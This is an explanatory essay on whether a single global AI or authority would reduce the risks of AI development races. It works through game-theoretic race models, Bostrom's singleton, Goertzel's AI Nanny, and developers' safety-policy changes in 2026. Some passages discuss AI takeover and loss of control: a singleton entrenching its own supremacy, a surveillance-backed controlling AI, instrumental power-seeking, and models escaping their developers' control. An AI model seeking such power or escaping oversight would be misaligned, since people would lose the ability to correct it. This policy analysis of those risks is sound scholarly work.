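# Would a Single Global AI Prevent the Dangers of Competition Among Many AI Systems?

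## What is a single global AI meant to prevent?

A single global AI is a hypothetical AI system, or many copies of one system under one control, with no rival of comparable power anywhere in the world. Some writers have proposed it, or a single worldwide authority over AI, as a remedy for competition. They fear that rival companies and states, and later the AI systems themselves, will push one another into outcomes that none of them wants. This fear covers two kinds of competition, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

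The development race is competition among companies or states to build more capable AI first. Two companies might each have a new model almost ready and want to spend six months checking it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. But each expects the other to take only a week and would lose customers if it took six months, so both take a week. Writers on AI call this pressure to move faster or take less care "race dynamics".

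In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers to days, which City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasted with the six months allowed for GPT-4 in 2023. Insiders said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI maintained that it still put safety first and pointed to its automated tests. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model whose documentation mentioned no safety testing. DeepSeek may have run tests without disclosing them, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* conceded, but the silence alone strengthened the argument for American companies to cut corners too, because a company can feel that pressure even if it only suspects that a rival has skipped tests.

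Competition among deployed systems begins later, once AI is used in markets, armies and institutions. Suppose that twenty investment firms run trading programs that react to one another within milliseconds. A firm that makes its program wait for a person's approval sells last in a falling market, so none of them waits, and one program's error can spread through all twenty before anyone has read an alert. Armies would face a harsher version of this pressure. If one side's missile batteries fire on an AI's judgement while the other side's wait for an officer, the side that waits may lose its batteries while the officer is still deciding. In both examples, the damage comes from how the systems respond to each other, so it can happen even if every system is well aligned, meaning that it pursues what its designers or users intend, and serves its principal (the person, company or state on whose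 behalf it acts) exactly as asked.

### The payoff table

Both kinds of competition can produce a coordination problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had chosen together. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, models this with two countries, exactly one of which will develop AI able to replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops it gains A and the other gains B. Each country either takes care or races. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing it; if only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either races, both lose c, which represents the risk of a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

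For illustration, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be one quarter (these numbers are not RAND's). Two careful countries can then expect 6 each. A country that races alone can expect 8 and its careful rival 4, before either pays the cost. With c at 1, the payoffs are as follows, Country 1's first:

| | Country 2 takes care | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 takes care** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

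Country 1 does better by racing whatever Country 2 does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if Country 2 doesn't race, and 5 rather than 3 if Country 2 does. Country 2 reasons the same way, so both race and get 5, although both could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries racing is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which neither country gains by changing its own choice alone.

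Now raise c to 3 and leave everything else as it was:

| | Country 2 takes care | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 takes care** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1 races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing against a careful rival now yields 5, less than the 6 from joint care. Racing is still better against a rival that races, since it yields 3 rather than 1. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both countries are careful and one where both race. Each country prefers the careful one if it can trust the other to be careful too, so the game is called a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. In this example, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma at c = 2, because racing alone raises a country's chance of winning by 0.25 and the winner gets 8 more than the loser. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma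 when it is smaller.

People disagree about which table fits AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the more pessimistic label to the leading companies' position. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this label is a mistake for states. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, would let its owner overpower other great powers. They reply that anyone who believes this should also expect a threatened rival to attack before the project is finished, and should regard losing control of such a system as a threat to national survival. The assumptions that make the prize large therefore also make c large.

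The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how high the risk of losing control of an AI must be before a developer does better by holding back when its rival also holds back. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, D the badness of losing control, and q the probability of losing control. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, compared with zero if nobody builds, so holding back is better when q exceeds W/(W + D). Someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer mutual restraint at any risk above 10%. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a rival that holds back cannot win.

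It does affect the question of trust, though. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. It would hold back if it could get the chance of Chinese defection below 10%, which is roughly what inspections would have to achieve. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes at length, thinks this is hopeless because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting.

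The RAND model also assumes that both countries see the same risks. If Country 1 instead puts c at 1 and Country 2 puts it at 3, Country 1 will race whatever Country 2 does, and Country 2 will race too because it can see this. A trust dilemma arises only if both countries fear the risks and each knows that the other does.

The same structures can appear among AI systems already at work. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how AI might concentrate power, describes a group of AIs that would all be better off if they did nothing but trade. But the first to retool for conflict gains a large advantage over the rest, so each has a reason to arm.

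### Bostrom's singleton

Players facing such a table can try to change the payoffs or build trust. A more drastic option is to remove one player, or to put somebody above both who can choose for them. The standard name for the result is a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency would have at least the power to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

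The term "singleton" covers more than machines. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom also allows for singletons without a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values together with the people who held them would count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A singleton need not be uniform inside; it might contain a great variety of agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does.

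What all singletons share, on his account, is the ability to solve global coordination problems. This is close to true by definition. An agency that nobody can threaten, and that controls the main features of the world, can impose the joint choice in the table above. It does not follow that it will want to, and Bostrom says plainly that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He claims the advantages only for a good one, which could prevent four things:

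- dangerous arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war;
- a race to colonise space that would burn up resources everyone might have shared, an outcome that the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts where no singleton exists;
- extreme inequality, in which one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources;
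- evolutionary pressures that favour whatever reproduces or competes best, even where this leads somewhere dreadful. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

The arms race corresponds to the development race, and the evolutionary worry is closer to competition among deployed systems. Extreme inequality is a different danger because it arises when a competition ends and the winner has what Bostrom elsewhere calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every rival. Bostrom notes that the winner might then form a singleton, but argues that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. A singleton can therefore be a remedy for a race or the result of winning one, and much depends on when it forms and who forms it. It might also last forever, which would be desirable only if it were a good singleton. This would be an extreme case of lock-in,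 a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

### Three meanings of "single"

Proposals for "one AI" tend to run together three arrangements that can exist separately.

With a single development project, one organisation would build all the most advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman mention suggestions for such a project, run internationally. It would end the development race, provided that nobody ran a secret rival. But the project could still produce hundreds of different systems and supply them to competing banks and hostile armies, and governments would remain independent. The dangers in the trading and missile examples would therefore remain.

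A single AI without a peer might be built by the winner of a race among fifty projects. It would not have prevented that race, and the prospect of building it may have caused the race. Nor does such an AI have to rule anybody, since governments could consult a lone superintelligence and sometimes ignore it. Mere uniformity is a weaker condition still, because two armies could run copies of the same model, each obeying its own generals, and remain adversaries. *Paths to singleton* treats agents with the same goals as effectively a single agent, but this leaves open whether copies with different principals would have the same goals.

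One top authority could preside over many AI systems from many developers. A world inspectorate might be enough if it could license every large data centre and shut down any of them, and no state could defy it. The authority could even be a moral code. Bostrom describes one that tells its followers to give preference to others who follow it. Once enough people follow the code and can detect and penalise cheating, outsiders are worse off than followers, so they join out of self-interest and the code becomes universal. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, he counts it as a singleton, even though nobody has built a machine or merged laboratories to create it.

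Evidence that a common authority could stop an arms race is not evidence for building a single AI. Merging laboratories would also not solve most of the problem of competition among deployed systems.

### The AI Nanny and the main camps

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the best-known early design for a single controlling AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The machine would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance, and in command of a large force of robots. It would delay the "Singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence with unpredictable results, until people had worked out how to make it go well. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

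The original Nanny was meant to be temporary, and its goals would include handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. Until then it would stop any technology that threatened its mission and work to abolish disease and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from altering its own goals, making itself rapidly smarter, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it. His argument has four factual premises: nobody can halt technical progress; ever smaller groups can do ever greater damage; people are losing the ability to monitor the danger; and a Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that can safely remake the world. He also makes the value judgement that permanent or very long restraint would be undesirable.

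Critics disputed the premise about difficulty at once. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, pointed readers of the forum LessWrong to the essay, the commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that a Nanny seemed even harder to make than a fully "Friendly" superintelligence, because it posed the usual problems and also had to carry out a specific wish. *Nanny AI* summarises Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's view that making a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems as making a Friendly superintelligence. *First human upload as AI Nanny* later proposed giving the job to a copied human mind to lower the risk.

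Some critics objected that Goertzel's Nanny would need a world government. He partly agreed, saying that either some party would install it without asking anyone or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. But governments able to do that would already have solved much of the coordination problem that the Nanny is meant to solve, and a party acting alone would give its rivals a strong reason to race. Critics also objected that any advanced AI would seek power and resources. Goertzel answered that this applies mainly to AIs struggling against rough equals, which the Nanny would not have. If he is right, competition is the source of the danger. Katzke and Futerman repeat the more common view that a sufficiently intelligent agent might seek power as a means to a wide range of goals. On that view, the absence of rivals gives much less protection.

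Goertzel's remedy is now one position among several. Advocates of a central solution want a single project or authority, usually an international one. Others want a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence, so that there is no such AI to compete with. A third camp wants to win the race, because they think someone will build superintelligence first and it should be their own side. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* quotes President Trump's version of this view, "whoever wins AI, wins". If the winner gained a decisive advantage, the race would also end in a singleton, but the losers would have had no part in designing it.

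A fourth camp wants rivals to remain separate but coordinate, in particular by pacing, which means advancing AI capability no faster than safety measures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted that critics called the understanding a cartel and that new products kept coming. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei went further on 30 November, when he announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next flagship model and argued that only law could bind the whole industry.

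The last camp wants to keep the world multipolar, with several actors of comparable power, rather than make it unipolar, with one actor holding decisive power. Its members hope that many AIs can check a dangerous one. How reasonable that hope is depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or harder it is to do damage than to prevent it.

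## Does a larger number of competing developers make disaster more likely?

The RAND model has exactly two countries, and each can only race or take care. Testing whether more competitors would add to the danger requires a model in which their number can vary and each decides how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this kind. It was published in a journal in 2016, and several later models extend or dispute it. The model covers only the development race, ending when the first team finishes its AI, so it does not address what deployed systems might later do to one another.

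### A race among n teams

The model has n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losing teams' precautions.

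Suppose µ is 1. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.6 scores 0.1. A rival with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3 scores 0.2, so the weaker and more careless team wins and the world faces a 70% chance of disaster. If µ were 10, the teams' capabilities would usually be several points apart, and a team could not close that gap by cutting safety, which is worth at most one point. So when µ is high, skill matters much more than willingness to take risks.

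The last quantity is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, so at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first took a position close to e = 0. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that when Compton heard that a bomb might ignite the oceans, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending mankind. He later decided to go ahead unless the chance was above about three in a million.

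Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium of this race. In the easiest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since every team is in the same position, all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. They then consider what happens if one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

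1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. This doesn't depend on the number of rivals, provided there is at least one. In a larger field a team is less likely to be running second, but the gap between second and first tends to be narrower, and the two effects cancel.
2. Winning is worth s to the team, and letting a rival win is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/µ.
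3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The cut therefore has an expected cost of ε/n.
4. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n) when µ is below e × n, and zero otherwise. The number of teams affects this risk through step 3. A team in a field of ten will probably lose whatever it does, and its carelessness can only cause a disaster if it wins. Its own precautions therefore matter less to it than they would if it had one rival, and it gains just as much by cutting them.

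With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. Each additional team raises the risk by less than the one before, so going from two teams to three adds 17 percentage points, while going from nine to ten adds only one. Nobody has measured µ or e for a real AI race, so these percentages show only the direction of the effect and are not forecasts.

Enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. Five teams with an enmity of 0.4 would face the same 50% risk as two bitter enemies. So Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing discoveries as well as encouraging groups to merge. In practice the two remedies are hard to compare, because it is harder to tell how much each company would hate to see another succeed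 than to count the companies.

### What the teams know about each other

Suppose next that each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's. A strong team can expect to win without taking risks, while a weak one has little hope unless it takes them. In equilibrium a team with capability x chooses safety x/k, up to the maximum of 1, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. The strongest team always wins. Averaging over its possible capabilities gives a risk of

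- 1 − (µ × n)/((n + 1) × k) when µ is below k;
- kⁿ/((n + 1) × µⁿ) otherwise.

Extra teams now have two opposite effects. They raise k, so a team of any given capability takes fewer precautions. But the winner is also the best of a larger field, so it is less likely to be weak and therefore reckless. The first effect is stronger when µ is low, so more teams mean more risk, but the second can be stronger when µ is high. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

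That is an exception to the rule that more competitors are worse, but a narrow one. Under the same formula, the risk reaches a minimum of about 3.1% with three or four teams, then climbs to 12.5% with seven and 34% with ten. To use this result to defend having many competitors, an adviser would have to know that skill mattered far more than risk-taking and roughly how many teams there were.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worth more whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader cannot be safer than Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With e = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's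 safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. At the same e, the leader can take full precautions once the gap reaches 0.5.

Adding teams always raises the risk here, because the top two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field. The average gap between them is µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five. The table gives the risk in all three cases, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

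| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 4, e = 0.5 | Five teams, µ = 4, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

In the right-hand half of the table, the teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities affects the risk more than the number of teams does. With five teams, the risk is 4.0% if each knows only its own capability and 26.5% if each also knows the others'. Reducing the number of teams to two under full information lowers the risk only to 12.0%. Armstrong and colleagues call this a case of dangerous knowledge, though they concede that secrecy would also make it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

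### A race with one team

The formulas hold only for two or more teams, so these results don't show that a single developer would be safest, even though fewer teams usually mean less risk. Both derivations start from the extra chance of winning that a team gains by cutting safety, and a lone team has no rivals to beat. Setting n to 1 anyway, with µ = 1 and e = 1, gives a risk of zero from the first formula and 50% from the one for teams that know only their own capability, but neither figure is meaningful.

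A lone team is certain to win and its payoff is s, so it chooses s = 1 and the risk is zero for every µ and e. This follows from assuming that precautions have no drawback except a lower score in the race, and that complete precautions remove all danger. Without a rival, the score doesn't matter, so the team has no reason to take fewer precautions. Because the model assumes that a monopolist would be safe, it can't be evidence that one would be.

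A small change to the model overturns the result. Suppose precautions also cost 0.6s² in money and time, a cost the original model leaves out. The lone team then maximizes s − 0.6s² by choosing s = 0.83, and runs a 17% risk of disaster even without a competitor. A real monopolist might also underestimate the danger, or want to be safe and not know how.

Polborn's model has the same weakness. He concludes that a single developer would choose a safer level than competing developers do, but in his model too, developers lose nothing directly by showing restraint. A developer that is certain to win gains nothing by loosening its restrictions, so it doesn't loosen them. Both models support the claim that rivalry gives developers an additional reason to take risks, but they don't show how much risk would remain without rivals. Most of it could remain if safety is expensive or nobody has worked out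 how to achieve it.

### Hostility, luck and falling behind

In the Armstrong model, each team chooses its precautions only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states whose technical knowledge grows randomly over time, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version that it understands less well. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of finishing first, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them.

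Here a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is so far behind that cutting corners would hardly help, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. But a capable and very hostile laggard will gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, and then the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level have little reason to cheat if they might get caught, and a runner who is far behind gives up. A runner who is somewhat behind is more dangerous, because he could still win by taking a shortcut.

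Of the factors they study, hostility has the most consistent effect. Most of the others raise the risk in some circumstances and lower it in others, while greater hostility either has no effect or raises it. Even safety research can raise the risk, because making a dangerous version somewhat safer may tempt a state to deploy it when it otherwise wouldn't have. They suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapons project, but that Russia might. The model always has exactly two states, so it cannot show how adding a third would change the risk, but it does show that competition between two can be dangerous or fairly safe, depending on who they are.

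Some experimental evidence supports the claim about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants raced each other, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and once both players had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. Participants often chose it even in the version with the highest private risk, where the maximum was 0.9. Because they were playing for an experimenter's rewards, the results are evidence of a human tendency but not of how strong it would be among AI company directors or heads of state, for whom the stakes are enormous.

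Luck also matters, because the weaker laboratory sometimes finishes first in real research, whereas the highest score always wins in the Armstrong model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) keeps the structure of that model for two states and adds chance through a quantity m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than the other's wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and over 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the Armstrong model.

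More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When progress is largely a matter of luck, a state gains little by cutting corners, so neither state does. Decisiveness also affects whether open information raises or lowers the risk. In one example with strong enmity, it is riskier for rivals to know each other's capability than to know only their own if m is above 6. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below 6, luck matters more and open information lowers the risk, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less hard. The large danger from a visible close race in the table above therefore depends on small leads being decisive.

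The model also bears on what happens when several developers release their systems. If the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. When neither state knows its own or the other's capability, with µ = 1, full enmity and no luck, the formula gives a risk of 50% if only the winner's precautions count and 75% if both states' precautions count equally. The number of states stays the same, but the number that can cause a disaster rises from one to two.

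Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of his country's missile production, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race, by contrast, began with the launch of Sputnik, a public demonstration that showed the Americans they were close behind. Both examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and the examples mainly show states speeding up. The models also predict that states will take less care, which needs separate evidence.

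A worse possible catastrophe can make rivals more careful in some models but not in others. In the RAND game from the first section, raising the cost c turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, because two careful countries avoid that cost altogether. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which players choose when to deploy. There the size of the catastrophe deters nobody, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that governs timing. A player who thinks that somebody will deploy the technology anyway faces the catastrophe whoever goes first, so only the prize affects the decision. Rivals who can watch each other and adjust their speed may do better. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk then rules out perpetual racing.

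### When the number of firms changes

Three recent economic models also vary the number of competitors, and their results conflict. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources, such as money and computer chips, between speed and safety. This removes the assumption that a lone developer gives up nothing by investing in safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed, which makes disaster more likely if the technology arrives.

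In their model, the expected value to a firm of building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) turns negative once the number of firms passes a critical number, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that stays out suffers from a catastrophe just as much as one that takes part, so once others are racing it may as well join and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn that AI may be disastrous while spending billions on it.

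The number of firms matters most in this model, but their resources matter too. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner. Whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, and in a market with few firms, extra resources may allow them to do more on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that adding a cautious public project as another competitor would improve matters in some circumstances, because private firms may respond by slowing down.

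Polborn's own model from the previous year leads to a different conclusion. Rivalry is still the source of the danger, but the danger is greatest with two players, and adding more makes them less reckless. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI a stronger competitor, but past an unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the player with the loosest restrictions determines whether the catastrophe happens. In equilibrium all players choose the same level of restriction, which depends on the preferences of the player most eager to win.

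The two kinds of model differ in who can cause a catastrophe. In the Armstrong model, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins, so each team has less to fear from its own carelessness when it has more competitors. In Polborn's model, any player can cause a catastrophe, even one that loses. Adding players therefore hardly reduces the risk a player takes by loosening its restrictions, but it does make slightly looser restrictions less likely to decide the contest, so each player has less reason to loosen them. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether a laboratory that loses the race could still cause a catastrophe, as Polborn's assumes.

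Polborn's result depends on how much the players value winning, however. His equilibrium condition implies that two players are the worst case only if the most eager one values winning no more than avoiding the catastrophe. If it valued winning ten times as much, the pressure to loosen restrictions would increase with the number of players, up to four. That preference would be strange if the catastrophe is extinction, but less so if it is a severe economic crisis, which Polborn says his model can also represent.

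The other, more serious qualification is that all his players face the same unknown threshold, so ten laboratories working at a given level are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. If each laboratory instead had an independent 5% chance of a fatal accident, the chance of at least one among ten would be about 40%. The world could therefore become more dangerous as the number of competitors grew, even if each became more careful.

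Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates the risk using both ways of counting. The labs in his model are passing through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. They choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower allows safety research to catch up. But each lab considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and arriving earlier also improves its chances of winning a commercial prize.

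In Gan's model, if the total danger at any given pace doesn't depend on how many labs there are, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. It stops rising at four because the labs are then devoting 95% of their computing power to capability, the most they can with 5% fixed for safety research. If each additional lab brings its own danger instead, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

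Gan takes his starting assumptions of three labs, a 75% risk and an 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he describes his results as illustrative. The comparisons between policies are more useful than the absolute risk levels. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%. Keeping three labs but making early arrival half as decisive for the prize lowers it to 49%. If the prize doesn't depend on speed, the risk falls to 12%, even with three labs. In this model, the reward for being early affects the risk more than the number of labs does.

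Gan's model also answers the one-team question better than the Armstrong model can, because his labs value a payoff less the later it comes and so lose by waiting even without rivals. A single lab in his formula would choose the same pace as three labs under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. It would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and still face a 6% probability of catastrophe. That assumes a very patient monopolist. One that could delay by no more than 12 months, perhaps because its government or investors would not wait longer, would face a 47% probability.

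## Has competition caused the harm seen so far?

The race models assume that precautions slow developers down and that developers mind losing, so they can't show that real developers behave this way. To blame a particular harm on competition, an investigator would have to trace the harm to a missing precaution and the missing precaution to pressure from a rival, and give some reason to think that a developer without rivals would have taken the precaution. In 2026 the leading companies published a good deal about precautions they had missed, but much less about why.

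### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise that it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment with promises that depend on what its competitors do. The company said it made the change because of a collective action problem, also called a coordination problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

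The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make a strong case for safety. Anthropic will then delay until it does at least as well.

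Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. That is roughly the situation in which the Armstrong model predicts the most danger, because a leader whose rivals know its position can take full precautions only if it is far enough ahead. Anthropic has in effect adopted the model's prediction as a rule. The rule is for the future, however, because "highly capable" meant an AI model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, which it regarded as mostly a clarification. The same wording appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

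The change is good evidence that people at a leading developer considered rivalry a reason to promise less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time, as PC Gamer reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The change is weaker evidence that rivalry has made anything less safe. Anthropic wrote that it feared pausing and being overtaken by careless rivals, but that this situation had not yet arisen. It therefore changed its promise because of a forecast about rivals, and a company that found a promise burdensome would have an obvious motive to make such a forecast.

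Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to rivals. It had come to think a fixed list of controls was too rigid, and it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, thinks making specific commitments was a mistake. A developer with no competitors would also have had to decide how to make promises about dangers it didn't know how to measure.

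The policy also describes a way rivalry could make safety more expensive. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced systems protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against the strongest attackers outside a common safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to defend against each other, but without one, each company has to pay for defences against the others as well as against criminals and spies.

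The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a narrower clause. If another developer produces a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area of risk. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, so a suspicion like the one created by DeepSeek's silence about testing would not be enough. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. However, OpenAI's internal safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they make ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and the clause's conditions do not apply to those decisions.

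The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's model will help anybody plan a cyberattack, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so OpenAI's refusal prevents little. But if OpenAI's own model might escape its control, a second dangerous model elsewhere doesn't make the first any safer. The two risks add up, as in Gan's calculation when each extra lab brings its own danger.

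Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and when it described its safeguards in detail in August 2026, it mentioned only tighter ones. The clause is a permission, so its existence doesn't show that OpenAI has used it.

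Time for safety testing is a better candidate for a precaution that competition removed. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had reportedly cut testing time by the time it adopted this framework. Insiders blamed pressure from rivals, and if they were right, competition led OpenAI to cut back a precaution. That still doesn't show the cut caused harm, because shorter tests are not always worse.

### The pauses of 2026

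Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026 while still competing with rivals. On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

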